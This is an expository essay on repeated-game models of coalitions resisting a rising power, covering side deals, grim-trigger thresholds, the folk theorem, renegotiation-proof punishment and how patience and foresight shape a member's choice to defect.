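# Patience and side deals in repeated coalition games against a rising power

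## A rising power, the coalition against it, and the offer of a separate deal

A coalition against a rising power is a group of parties, usually states, that pool their strength to stop one actor from dominating them all. The rising power can offer one partner a separate deal, and if that partner accepts, the rest are weaker. In 1795, for example, Prussia made its own peace with revolutionary France while Austria and Britain fought on. Repeated-game theory, the mathematical study of parties who face the same choice again and again, is a common tool for working out when a coalition will survive such offers. The answer depends largely on patience, meaning how much weight each partner gives to the future.

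The *leader* is the rising power, a would-be hegemon. A *member* is any state, firm or, in principle, AI system in the coalition against the leader. In a *side deal*, the leader gives or promises a member something in return for leaving the coalition or standing aside. A member *defects* if it accepts the deal and *holds firm* if it refuses and keeps contributing to the coalition.

### One leader, three members

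Suppose a leader faces a coalition of three members. In each period, which might be a year, every member decides whether to keep contributing. Contributing requires an immediate sacrifice, such as soldiers, weapons, or the trade a member loses by imposing an embargo. The benefit is that the leader does not win, and most of this benefit comes later, since defeat could leave every member at the leader's mercy for years. The leader can beat any two members but not all three together. Each member is therefore *pivotal*, meaning that the coalition cannot stop the leader without it.

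Each member bears the full cost of its own contribution, but the contribution protects all three. For this reason, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treated defence against a common enemy as a collective good. Once an alliance has deterred the enemy, it cannot feasibly withhold the benefit from a member that paid nothing. Each government weighs the price of another division against its own safety and ignores the benefit to its allies, so the alliance as a whole buys too little. In the paper's simplest example, Big Atlantis values defence more than Little Atlantis does, and Little Atlantis stops buying any once Big Atlantis buys more than Little Atlantis would have bought alone.

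NATO's defence budgets for 1964 roughly fit this picture. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5 and Luxembourg 1.7, although Portugal, with one of the smallest economies in the alliance, spent 7.7. The temptation to slacken seems to fade in a major war. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Britain kept up its effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation steadily strengthened its side. Pivotal members can slacken less than Little Atlantis can, because the defence fails without them. Still, a member may have reasons to slacken even without an offer, and a side deal adds a reward.

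### Why the leader prefers to split the coalition

Political scientists call an attempt to break up an opposing coalition, or to keep one from forming, a wedge strategy. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, Crawford (2011) argues that the wedge strategies likely to matter most work by "selective accommodation", which uses concessions, compensation and other inducements to detach a potential opponent and isolate the remaining ones. His example of an expansionist power doing this is Germany's courtship of the Soviet Union in 1939. Britain tried something similar with Italy in the late 1930s, but for defensive reasons.

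The obvious attraction of a separate deal is its price, since a leader that needs to remove only one pivotal member can pay that member and avoid fighting three. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) uses a small game that illustrates a less obvious attraction. The game, based on work by the political scientist Barry Weingast, has a leader and two other players. When the leader successfully seizes wealth from one of them, the victim loses 6 and the leader gains 3, because the seizure destroys half of the wealth. Resisting lowers a player's payoff, and resistance succeeds only if both players resist.

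If the leader moves against both players, it stands to gain 6 units, but its victims share an interest in resisting. Two outcomes are then stable: both resist, or both give in because each expects the other to. If the leader instead seizes 3 units from one player and gives 1 of them to the other, it keeps only 2, but joint resistance is no longer a stable outcome. The favoured player would only lose by resisting, and the victim, anticipating this, gives in too. The leader therefore gives up 4 units of possible gain to avoid resistance. This reasoning covers a single round between players who care only about their own payoffs; Cason and Mui also study players who would resist on principle.

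However, buying off a coalition member requires the divider to give up something of value. In *The Power to Divide*, Crawford ranks the techniques by how much they require. Appeasement, which he defines as sacrificing a primary interest, requires the most, and dividers rarely use it. Concessions and compensation involve secondary interests. The divider can also simply give the target diplomatic support in a dispute with a third party. It can deliver the inducement immediately, promise it for later, or do some of each. Flexibility may look like weakness and invite further demands. Other powers can also make competing offers, so the target weighs the content and credibility of each. How much a divider will offer depends on what Crawford calls the target's strategic weight, its capacity to swing the outcome of a war or crisis, which is high for a pivotal member.

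The leader can use coercion as well as rewards. In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) consider an outsider who loses when others cooperate and who can divide them by bribing them, penalizing them or sabotaging their communication. Izumikawa, in a theory of wedge strategies, argues that dividers usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when they perceive a grave threat and lack the means to reward. A side deal is a wedge strategy that uses rewards, though it is often backed by a threat.

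### A single round

The *stage game* is the single round that the players repeat. The table gives one member's payoff in that round. It uses the numbers from the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in Slantchev's *Game Theory* (2004), extended to three members.

| The member's choice | Both other members hold firm | At least one other member defects |
|---|---|---|
| Hold firm | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

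A member that defects alone gets 3, because it saves its contribution and collects the leader's payment. A member that holds firm after another has left gets 0, because it has contributed to a defence that no longer works. If several defect at once, the leader has little reason to pay any of them well, and each gets 1. The leader makes no choice in this version of the game; its offer is part of the payoffs.

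A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If all three members hold firm, any one can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, so this is not an equilibrium. If all three defect, a member that switched to holding firm would drop from 1 to 0. Universal defection is therefore an equilibrium, and it is the only one in a single round, although it gives each member 1 instead of the 2 it would get if all held firm.

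A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the table, the worst the other two members can do to a member is defect. The member then chooses between 0 and 1, so its minmax payoff is 1. Slantchev notes that no equilibrium, in the single round or in the repeated game, gives a player less than its minmax payoff, however patient the players are. This limits how severely the others can threaten a defector.

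### Many rounds

In the repeated game, the members play the same round many times, and each sees what the others did before. A strategy is now a rule that fixes a choice after every possible history, so a member can base its choice in one round on how the others behaved in earlier ones. The usual model has infinitely many rounds, mainly to avoid a known last one. In a known final round of this game, every member would defect, whatever had happened earlier. Nothing would then protect cooperation in the round before, so members would defect there too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

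The *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next period counts as 0.9 today, and the same payoff ten periods away counts as about 0.35. A more patient player has a δ closer to 1. Uncertainty about survival has much the same effect as impatience. Rasmusen (2005) explains in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* that a game with a constant chance of ending in each period still behaves like an infinite game with discounting. If that chance is 5 per cent, a member with δ = 0.9 should count a payoff of 1 next period as 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855.

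To value a whole stream of payoffs, one adds them up with these weights and multiplies by (1 − δ):

(1 − δ) Σ δ^t · (payoff in period t), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Multiplying the discounted sum by (1 − δ) puts it on the same scale as a single round's payoff. A steady 2 per period adds up to 2/(1 − δ), which is 20 when δ = 0.9, but its normalised value is 2, which is easier to compare with a single round's payoff of 3. The normalised sum is a weighted average of payoffs over time. With δ = 0.9, the current period has a weight of 0.1 and all later periods together have a weight of 0.9; with δ = 0.25, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A stream that pays 0 now and 2 in every later period is therefore worth 1.8 to a member with δ = 0.9, but only 0.5 to one with δ = 0.25.

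Repetition also calls for a stricter idea of equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Rasmusen gives the example of a chain store that faces possible rivals in 20 towns. "Always fight" for the chain and "never enter" for the rivals form a Nash equilibrium, since the chain never has to fight if the threat keeps every rival out. But once a rival has opened in the last town, sharing the market is more profitable for the chain than fighting, and there is no later rival to deter. The threat therefore fails in the last town and, by the same reasoning, in the town before it. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to be best responses to one another after every history, including histories that would never arise if everyone followed the plan. A coalition's threat to punish defectors has to meet this standard,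 and so do the most convincing versions of grim trigger and the folk theorem, the usual arguments that patient members can stay together.

### What a side deal pays over time

Five letters describe the position of a member with an offer in front of it. They keep these meanings throughout.

- **c** is the member's payoff per period while the coalition holds, after the cost of contributing. In the table it is 2.
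- **b** is the one-off payoff in the period of defection, 3 in the table.
- **r** is the payoff per period that the leader promises for later.
- **s** is the payoff per period if the leader wins and breaks its word. The table suggests 1, the payoff when everyone defects, though a leader that has won might be able to push a former opponent lower.
- **q** is the probability that the leader keeps its word.

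A member that holds firm in a lasting coalition receives c in every period. A member that defects receives b once, then r in every later period if the leader keeps its word (probability q) or s in every later period if the leader does not. The table omits r and q because they describe a promise about later periods, and the table shows only current payoffs.

### Two opposed intuitions about patience

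Many people first expect patient members to stay in the coalition, because the reward b comes once, while the harm of living under a victorious leader, the gap between c and s, recurs in every later period. A member with a high δ gives those periods nearly their full weight. This agrees with what Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, calls the received wisdom of cooperation theory, that a longer "shadow of the future" makes cooperation sustainable and so more likely.

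Some historical work suggests the same. The political scientist David Edelstein, in his 2017 book on rising powers, traces the behaviour of declining states to their time horizons, meaning how heavily their governments discount the future. According to the Modern War Institute's review of the book, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, he argues that governments that discount the future heavily tend to overlook long-term shifts in power in favour of short-term gains. His cases run from Bismarck's Germany to the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Edelstein told Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018) that he had found a lot of cooperation in the early years of relationships between rising and declining powers, where the literature had led him to expect rivalry. If he is right, impatience allows a rising power to continue its rise. But the review objects that he offers no way to measure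 time horizons, and without one it is hard to tell short-sighted governments from those that had other reasons to cooperate.

One might instead expect patience to make a member easier to win over, because much of what a leader can offer may lie in the future: a share of the spoils, a secure border, a privileged place in the order it means to build. A patient member gives r almost full weight, while an impatient one gives it little. A related expectation appears in the study of alliances. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, observes that scholars have traditionally expected states to balance against a threatening power, while practitioners through the ages have expected them to bandwagon, or join it. A state doesn't need patience to bandwagon, since it may join the stronger side for plunder it can collect next month. Patience makes joining more attractive only when the profit comes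 late.

Repetition helps the leader here as well. Cason and Mui call it a "two-edged sword" because a leader can reward and punish past conduct just as members can. The leader can keep sharing the spoils with a favoured member while that member stays quiet, and make that member the next victim if it resists. Fearon's qualification of the received view instead concerns the bargaining before an agreement exists. States that expect to live with a deal for a long time have more reason to hold out for better terms, which may delay the agreement.

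## How repeated play can keep a coalition together: grim trigger and the folk theorem

The argument that patience holds a coalition together depends on members expecting to lose the coalition's protection for good if they take the leader's payment. The simplest strategy that creates this threat is *grim trigger*: cooperate until someone defects, then never cooperate again. Suppose for now that nobody believes the leader's promises of later payment. Then a member's decision about an offer depends only on c, b and s.

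### The grim-trigger threshold

If every member follows grim trigger, a member that holds firm receives c in every period, and the normalised value of that stream is c. A member that defects receives b now and s in every later period. The current period has a weight of 1 − δ and all later periods together have a weight of δ, so defection is worth (1 − δ)b + δs. The member holds firm if

c ≥ (1 − δ)b + δs.

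The right-hand side equals b − δ(b − s). Moving the terms around, and using the fact that b is larger than s, gives

δ ≥ (b − c) / (b − s).

In the three-member table, b is 3, c is 2 and s is 1, so the threshold is 1/2. Slantchev derives the same figure for the two-player game and shows that it makes no difference when a player defects. Waiting ten periods before defecting shrinks the gain and the later losses by the same factor.

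With a more tempting offer, where b = 8, c = 3 and s = 0, the threshold is (8 − 3)/(8 − 0) = 0.625. A member with δ = 0.5 values defection at 4 and takes the deal, since holding firm is worth only 3. A member with δ = 0.9 values defection at 0.8 and refuses. Comparing the gain and the loss directly gives the same threshold. Defection brings 5 extra at once but loses the member 3 in each later period. Those later losses are worth 3 × δ/(1 − δ) today, which equals 5 when δ = 0.625.

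The same inequality shows how much the leader must offer a member to leave. With c = 3 and s = 0, b must exceed 3/(1 − δ), which is 8 for a member with δ = 0.625, 30 for one with δ = 0.9 and 300 for one with δ = 0.99. A leader with enough resources can still get any member to leave, but a patient member may require a larger offer than its departure is worth to the leader.

The threshold also depends on c and s. If the other members take over part of a wavering member's costs and raise its c from 3 to 4, the threshold drops from 0.625 to 0.5. If the member expects milder treatment after a defeat, so that s is 1 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 0.71. A small chance that the game will end can also lead a member to defect. With the original payoffs, a member with δ = 0.65 would stay in a coalition that was sure to continue. If it expects a 5 per cent chance that the game will end in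 each period, its effective δ is only about 0.62, just below the threshold, and it defects.

### Whether members would carry out the threat

The punishment must also be credible, because a subgame-perfect equilibrium cannot rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. After a defection, grim trigger requires every member to defect. In the table, a member that held firm while the others defected would get 0 instead of 1 and would change nothing in later periods. Defecting is therefore its best response, so the threat is credible.

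Grim trigger works only if each member stops contributing after any defection, including its own. Slantchev describes a "naïve" version that responds only to defections by others. Under this version, a member that has just defected is supposed to go back to contributing while the others punish it. It would do better to keep defecting, so it would not follow the strategy.

The punishment does not have to last forever, but a shorter one requires more patience. With the payoffs in the table, one period of punishment is never enough, because the defector gains 1 today and loses 1 tomorrow, and tomorrow's loss counts for less. Two periods are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and longer punishments lower the threshold towards the grim-trigger figure of 0.5. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, does surprisingly badly, since in Slantchev's two-player game it is subgame perfect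 only when δ is exactly 0.5.

### What the folk theorem states

Grim trigger shows that patient members can sustain full cooperation. The *folk theorem* covers many other arrangements. It got its name because game theorists knew the result before anyone had published a proof. In its basic form it runs as follows:

If feasible payoffs give every player more than its minmax payoff, then for every δ below 1 that is close enough to 1, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which the players receive those payoffs on average.

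Payoffs are *feasible* if the players can reach them by mixing outcomes of the stage game, for instance by taking turns or tossing a coin that everyone can see. The proof uses the threat that if one player departs from the agreed plan, the others will hold it to its minmax payoff forever.

That threat may not be credible, because punishing can hurt the punishers. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder threat, in which the players return permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Nobody gains by departing alone from such an equilibrium, so the resulting strategies are subgame perfect. The theorem is narrower, however, because it covers only payoffs that give everyone more than that stage-game equilibrium does. In the three-member table this restriction rules out nothing, because the payoff from universal defection equals the minmax payoff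 of 1.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the wider result for subgame-perfect equilibria. It always holds with two players. In their proof for three or more, the other players minmax a defector just long enough to wipe out its gain. They then move to a new plan that gives the punishers slightly higher payoffs as a reward for carrying out the punishment. Any player that shirks its part is punished next.

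This requires the coalition to be able to reward the punishers without rewarding the defector. Fudenberg and Maskin call the condition "full dimensionality", meaning that the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax level must have as many dimensions as there are players. In their example where it fails, three players always receive the same payoff, which is 1 if all three make the same choice and 0 otherwise. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4 on average, at any δ below 1, because a punishment would hurt all three equally.

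A coalition whose members shared only their common safety would be in much the same position. Real members also bear their own burdens, such as troops and lost trade, and the coalition can treat one member worse than another by shifting these burdens.

### What the theorem assumes

The members play the same stage game every period, with the same players and payoffs. A member that loses heavily this year faces the same choice next year. No player is ever eliminated, so punishers are still there to collect their bonus later.

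The standard folk theorem assumes that every player sees what the others did. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) relaxes this assumption. In its model, the players see only a public outcome that depends partly on chance, and the theorem still holds if that outcome helps them work out who deviated. More exactly, there must be plans of action under which no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by another. Suppose three members impose an embargo and can observe only the goods that reach the leader. If a leak through one border looks like a leak through another, the members know that someone has cheated but not whom to punish. If the two borders carry different goods, the mix that gets through helps them identify who cheated.

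The game has no known last period from which cooperation could unravel. Fudenberg and Maskin show that even when the last period is known, a little uncertainty about the members can prevent unravelling. Suppose a member has a small probability of being a "crazy" type that keeps to the agreement as long as everyone else has and otherwise defects. In a long enough game, ordinary members then also keep to the agreement until fairly near the end, because defecting would lose them the cooperation of any crazy partner. The result depends on the kind of craziness that members suspect, and by varying it Fudenberg and Maskin can produce the whole range of outcomes that the infinite game allows.

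The strategies in the proofs also punish only a member that defects alone. If several deviate at once, the others carry on as if nothing had happened. Nash equilibrium allows this because it requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but it leaves open whether the coalition could withstand a joint defection.

Finally, the players must be patient enough. The theorem guarantees that some threshold below 1 exists for the discount factor, but the threshold depends on the payoffs and might be 0.5 or 0.99.

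### Patience permits loyalty but does not predict it

If δ is high enough, all three members in the table can hold firm forever and receive 2 each. They can also settle on letting one member take the leader's money every tenth period. Payoffs then average about 2.1 for that member and 1.8 for the others, so everyone still gets more than the minmax payoff of 1.

Immediate surrender is also an equilibrium, however impatient the members are. If each member expects the others to defect in every period whatever happens, its best response is to defect in every period too. Slantchev notes that, for any stage game, playing one of its Nash equilibria in every period is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game. A higher δ therefore adds equilibria in which the members stay loyal, but it does not remove the one in which they surrender immediately.

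The divide-and-conquer game studied by Cason and Mui has the same problem. When played once, it has three equilibria in pure strategies (those without randomisation), and in each the leader seizes something from at least one member. All three remain equilibria when the game is repeated. Weingast stressed that repetition also allows victims and beneficiaries to cooperate against the leader. But a favoured member that resists risks the leader's punishment, and Cason and Mui point out that the partner it defended may not defend it later.

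Slantchev finds it troubling that game theory has no way of choosing among these equilibria. Economists usually focus on an efficient and symmetric one, arguing that people may well coordinate on it. He thinks this justification comes from outside the theory.

Patience makes the loyal equilibrium less risky to try. Suppose a member in the three-member game believes with probability p that both of the others are following grim trigger, and otherwise expects at least one of them to defect from the start. Holding firm then beats defecting if p is at least (1 − δ)/δ. With δ = 0.6, the member has to be about 67 per cent confident in its partners. With δ = 0.9, it needs only about 11 per cent, because the loss from being let down once is small compared with the gains from many years of a working coalition. But this calculation assumes that a member that trusted the wrong partners loses only one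 period's contribution and then carries on at a payoff of 1. A member that might lose its army or its independence in that first period would want much more confidence.

### A repeated contest against a hegemon

The leader in the three-member game makes no choice of its own. *Group cooperation against a hegemon* (Cheikbossian, 2021) instead studies a group of any size whose opponent reacts to what the group does. The working-paper version, *Group Cooperation against an Incumbent* (Cheikbossian, 2019), has the same structure but calls the hegemon an "incumbent" and grim trigger "Nash reversion".

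In each period, n members and the hegemon compete for a prize. Each member chooses how much effort to put in and bears the burden of that effort alone. If the members' efforts add up to X and the hegemon's effort is Y, the group wins with probability X/(X + Y). The prize is a public good for the group, so every member enjoys its full value when the group wins. The members value the prize at least as highly as the hegemon does, and v is the ratio of their valuation to the hegemon's. The hegemon makes its best reply to the group's effort in each period and has no long-run strategy.

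When members consider only their own interests, the group wins with probability v/(1 + v), however many members it has. A larger group has more contributors, but each contributes less, and in this model the two effects cancel. If the members choose their efforts jointly, the probability rises to vn/(1 + vn).

Suppose three members each value the prize at 100, as the hegemon does. Without cooperation, they win half the time and each averages 41.7 per period, net of effort. With cooperation, they win three-quarters of the time and each averages 56.3. A member who secretly plans to contribute nothing while the other two cooperate can expect 66.7 in that period. By the earlier formula, with b = 66.7, c = 56.3 and s = 41.7, grim trigger holds the group together if δ is at least (66.7 − 56.3)/(66.7 − 41.7), or about 0.42.

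Olson and many later writers argued that larger groups find it harder to cooperate. In Cheikbossian's model, the opposite holds under grim trigger, where each additional member from three upwards lowers the threshold. When the group grows from three members to ten, the benefit of cooperation over non-cooperation rises from 14.6 to 35.1 per period, because free-riding does more damage in a larger group. This makes the threat of returning to non-cooperation more severe. The temptation to defect also falls, from 10.4 to 7.4, because each member contributes less and so saves less by withholding its contribution. As the number of members grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero.

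A higher v also lowers the threshold. Members who care more about the prize contribute more, so they would save more by shirking, but they would lose even more if cooperation broke down.

### When the group can renegotiate

Cheikbossian doubts that grim trigger is realistic. The punishment is permanent, and it hurts the punishers as much as the defector. After a defection, every member would gain by agreeing to forget it and start again. If members can freely make such an agreement, a would-be defector can expect it, so the threat does not deter defection.

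He therefore looks for a punishment that survives renegotiation. Under the test Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed in 1989, the members must never reach a point where all of them would prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. A strategy called Penance-p passes this test. After a defection, p of the members stop contributing for one period. The rest, including the defector, keep contributing at the level that would be best for a group of their size. Full cooperation then resumes. The punishers free-ride while the defector contributes, so they do not want to cancel the punishment.

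The punishers benefit only if the remaining contributors still have a good chance of winning, which limits p to about half the group. Half of a large group can do nearly as well against the hegemon as the whole group, so the defector hardly suffers. With ten members, equal valuations and five punishers, the group's chance of winning drops from 91 to 83 per cent for one period, and the defector's payoff in that period is 69.4 instead of 82.6. Under grim trigger, the payoff would fall to 47.5 permanently.

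In groups of six or more, the binding constraint is that the remaining contributors must keep contributing during the punishment, when each of them is also tempted to free-ride. The table gives the lowest discount factor that sustains full cooperation, calculated from Cheikbossian's formulas.

| Number of members | Grim trigger, v = 1 | Grim trigger, v = 2 | With renegotiation, v = 1 | With renegotiation, v = 2 |
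|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Renegotiation reverses the effect of group size, so the threshold approaches 1 as the group grows. A small exception is that adding a member to an odd-sized group can make cooperation easier, because it allows one more punisher. Valuing the prize more still helps, but it hardly matters in a group of 100. Cheikbossian suggests that real groups lie between free renegotiation and none, and that the difficulty of renegotiating may depend on group size. If large coalitions find it hard to reopen an agreement, they may keep some of grim trigger's deterrent effect.

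The hegemon in this model never offers anyone a side deal, so a defector gains only the effort it saves. If the hegemon could offer bribes, the amount it needed would depend heavily on the form of punishment. In the ten-member group, with a prize worth 100 to everyone and δ = 0.9, it would have to pay a member about 309 to make a single defection worthwhile under grim trigger, but only about 4.5 under Penance-p.

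The model also has no pivotal members. If one of the ten stops contributing, the group's chance of winning falls only from 91 to 90 per cent, and the hegemon competes for the same prize again in the next period whatever the result.

### A leader who may win for good

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail if the leader can win a victory that the members cannot later undo:

- The game changes from one period to the next. Each success can bring the leader territory, revenue or new allies, which makes the coalition weaker in the next round. After a final victory there is no next round of the same game.
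- Members can drop out. A conquered state cannot punish a defector, and it cannot collect the bonus that Fudenberg and Maskin's strategies promise to punishers.
- Members may have no time to forgive. Tit-for-tat, a fixed spell of punishment and Penance-p all rely on the coalition surviving the punishment and then resuming cooperation. If a pivotal member leaves, the leader may win in that very period.
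- Members do not always see what the others have done, since the leader has good reason to pay in secret.
- More than one member may defect at the same time, especially if the leader approaches several of them together.

The grim-trigger inequality applies better here than the folk theorem does. A pivotal member that lets the leader win permanently receives b once and s in every later period, whether or not its former partners meant to punish it. But the inequality leaves out r, the payoff per period that the leader promises for later, and a patient member weighs that promise almost as heavily as s.

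## What patience does to the value of a side deal

A member that takes the leader's promises seriously has to compare payoffs that may lie decades apart. People tend to expect a "far-sighted" member to do this well. Such a member may care about later years nearly as much as about this one, expect to survive to see them, plan a long way ahead, or be good at working out how others will respond to its moves. These traits need not go together, and only the first two belong in the discount factor δ.

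### Four traits that "far-sighted" can mean

*Pure time preference* is the weight a member gives to a payoff it is sure to receive, based on when the payoff comes. The *chance of continuation* is the probability that the contest, and the member's part in it, lasts for another period. A member's effective δ is the product of the two. If a government values a guaranteed payoff next year at 0.99 of the same payoff now, but gives the contest only an 80 per cent chance of lasting that long, its effective δ is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79. A king whose throne is secure but who strongly prefers earlier payoffs might have the same δ.

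Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, used this equivalence to create patient and impatient players in a laboratory. They gave some participants a 90 per cent chance that each further round would count towards their earnings, and others a 30 per cent chance. Outside the laboratory, anyone trying to raise a low δ needs to know why it is low. A guarantee of military help might improve the government's 80 per cent chance, but it would not raise the king's δ.

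A member's *planning horizon* is the number of periods it takes into account. The offer from the previous section had b = 8, c = 3 and s = 0. If nobody believes the leader's promises, as before, a member with δ = 0.99 that counts only this period and the next values holding firm at about 6 and defecting at 8, so it defects. A member with δ = 0.7 and no limit on its horizon holds firm, because its δ is above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.625. The horizon is also separate from the chance of continuation. A ministry may feel sure that an alliance will last for thirty years and still budget for only two. A government in exile may plan fifty years of reconstruction even though it doesn't know whether it will last another few months.

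*Foresight* is the ability to work out how others will respond to a move, and how still others will respond to that. A very patient member may lack it, and might count on receiving the promised r every year without considering whether a leader that has already won would still need its friendship. An impatient ruler, with δ = 0.3, might foresee the betrayal and take the money anyway because the betrayal comes late. Foresight doesn't require a long planning horizon, since a whole chain of replies may play out within a week, so a minister who expects to lose office next month can still be an excellent judge of rivals.

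Offering a person or an AI system a choice between a sooner and a later reward therefore tests, at most, what goes into δ, and not foresight.

### Foresight without discounting

A separate theory of foresight grew out of work on binding agreements. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed the *stable set*, a set of outcomes in which no outcome dominates another and every outcome outside it is dominated by one inside. One outcome dominates another if some group prefers it and can bring it about on its own. A group may still object to a stable outcome, but only by moving to an outcome outside the set, which another group would then overturn.

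John Harsanyi objected in 1974 that this last step assumes short-sighted groups. As Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, explain, a group may make the first move precisely because it wants the outcome that follows from the second. Suppose a member receives 3 per period in the coalition and the leader offers it 2 to stand aside. Looking one move ahead, the member refuses. But suppose also that its partners, once they had lost it, would rather pay it 4 to return than carry on alone. A member that anticipates this leaves, because it expects to end up with 4. (The coalition has to survive the member's absence, so the manoeuvre suits a member that is not pivotal.)

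Harsanyi's replacement, *farsighted dominance*, allows a chain of moves from one outcome to another, provided every group that moves prefers the final outcome to the one it moves away from. Chwe, in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, applied the same idea to groups that act publicly but cannot make binding contracts, which is closer to the position of states. Each group considers that another may react to its move, that a third may react to that, and so on without limit.

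Farsighted dominance has no discount factor, so players consider only the final outcome, however bad the steps on the way. Ray and Vohra note that if payoffs along the chain matter, a model in which players receive them in real time would be better. They also cite a real-time model by Hideo Konishi and Debraj Ray whose results require a discount factor close to 1. Theories of foresight may therefore assume that players are patient, and a member that cannot bear the interim losses will not behave as they predict.

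Foresight, like patience, makes loyalty possible but does not rule out surrender. Suzuki and Muto (2000), in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, applied both a farsighted stable set and Chwe's concept to the two-player game, where one-round reasoning rules out cooperation. They found that when the players choose independently and do not randomise, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. A player thinking of exploiting a cooperative partner can see that the partner will defect in turn, leaving both worse off. But a player in mutual defection can see that cooperating first would only invite exploitation.

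For larger groups, the results depend heavily on what a departing group can do to those it leaves. Harsanyi's version lets the departing group dictate how everyone else divides their payoffs. Ray and Vohra remove this power, objecting that no group has it over outsiders. If every possible breakaway group would receive strictly less in total on its own than it does under an arrangement, Ray and Vohra's definition makes that arrangement stable among farsighted players, whereas Harsanyi's makes it unstable, at least in games where players can transfer payoffs freely.

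This is only limited comfort for a coalition facing a leader. Ray and Vohra assume that a group's departure does not change the payoffs of groups it had no part in, and they say the condition would need modifying where it does. Here it does, because everyone else's position collapses when a pivotal member leaves. Ray and Vohra (2019), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, also point to a weakness in the concept itself. A group's move has to improve on the existing outcome, but a different move might be better still for the group. A member predicted to accept one side deal might therefore have a better one available.

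### Adding the leader's promise

The rest of the calculation assumes that a member has an unlimited planning horizon and has already formed a view of how the others will behave. It adds the promise to the grim-trigger condition, and is an illustration rather than a result from a published model.

The promise replaces s, the payoff in each later period, with an expected payoff of qr + (1 − q)s. The member therefore holds firm if

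c ≥ (1 − δ)b + δ[qr + (1 − q)s].

If nobody believes the promise, q is 0 and the condition reduces to the one for grim trigger.

As δ approaches 1, the weight on b approaches zero. A payment of 8 adds 0.8 to the value of defecting when δ = 0.9, but only 0.08 when δ = 0.99. In the limit, b drops out and the member compares c with qr + (1 − q)s. An extremely patient member is therefore very hard to tempt with an immediate payment, but may still be easy to tempt with a believable promise.

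Suppose b = 8, c = 3 and s = 0, as before, and the leader also promises r = 5. The table gives the highest q at which a member still holds firm.

| δ | Contribution of b to the value of defecting | Highest q at which the member holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.40 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 0 | 0.60 |

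Patience helps the coalition throughout this table, but by diminishing amounts. Raising δ from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the tolerable q by 0.32, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.11. If members think the leader is more than 60 per cent likely to keep its word, no degree of patience will keep them in the coalition, because the promise is then worth more per period than the coalition.

Even a doubtful promise makes a large difference. At q = 0.5, the expected later payoff is 2.5, and the δ needed to hold firm rises from 0.625 to about 0.91. The planning horizon also matters more, because holding firm now gains the member only 0.5 in each later period, against an immediate sacrifice of 5. A member with δ = 0.99 would have to count eleven periods beyond the present one before holding firm became the better choice.

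The leader's best way to improve its offer depends on how patient the recipient is. For a member with δ = 0.99, doubling b to 16 lowers the highest tolerable q only from 0.59 to 0.57, while doubling r to 10 lowers it to 0.29. For a member with δ = 0.7, doubling b is enough to make it defect even if it thinks the promise is worthless.

The severity of a betrayal also matters. If betrayal still left the member with s = 1, an extremely patient member would defect once q exceeded 0.5. If betrayal meant ruin, with s = −10, q would have to exceed about 0.87. A reputation for destroying former opponents therefore makes members less willing to accept a leader's side deals, and a mild occupation policy makes them more willing.

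### When the patient members leave

The effect of patience reverses when the side deal brings the member little at first and more later. Suppose b is only 1, because the leader can offer nothing until it has won and the member loses its partners' trade in the meantime. Suppose also that c is still 3, s = 0 and qr = 4 (for example, r = 5 and q = 0.8). Defecting is then worth (1 − δ) + 4δ = 1 + 3δ, which exceeds 3 when δ is above 2/3. A member with δ = 0.5 values the deal at 2.5 and stays, while one with δ = 0.9 values it at 3.7 and leaves.

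Political instability can hold the coalition together when a member is offered a deal like this. A member with δ = 0.7 would accept the deal if the contest were certain to continue. A 5 per cent chance that the contest ends in each period lowers the member's effective δ to 0.665, just under the 2/3 needed to accept, so it stays in the coalition.

Whether patience helps or harms the coalition depends on how both b and the expected later payoff compare with c.

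| | Expected later payoff below c | Expected later payoff above c |
|---|---|---|
| **b above c** | Patient members hold firm; impatient ones defect | All defect |
| **b below c** | All hold firm | Patient members defect; impatient ones hold firm |

The usual argument for patience describes the top-left cell. It assumes, often implicitly, that a member's payoffs will be lower after it defects than they would be in the coalition.

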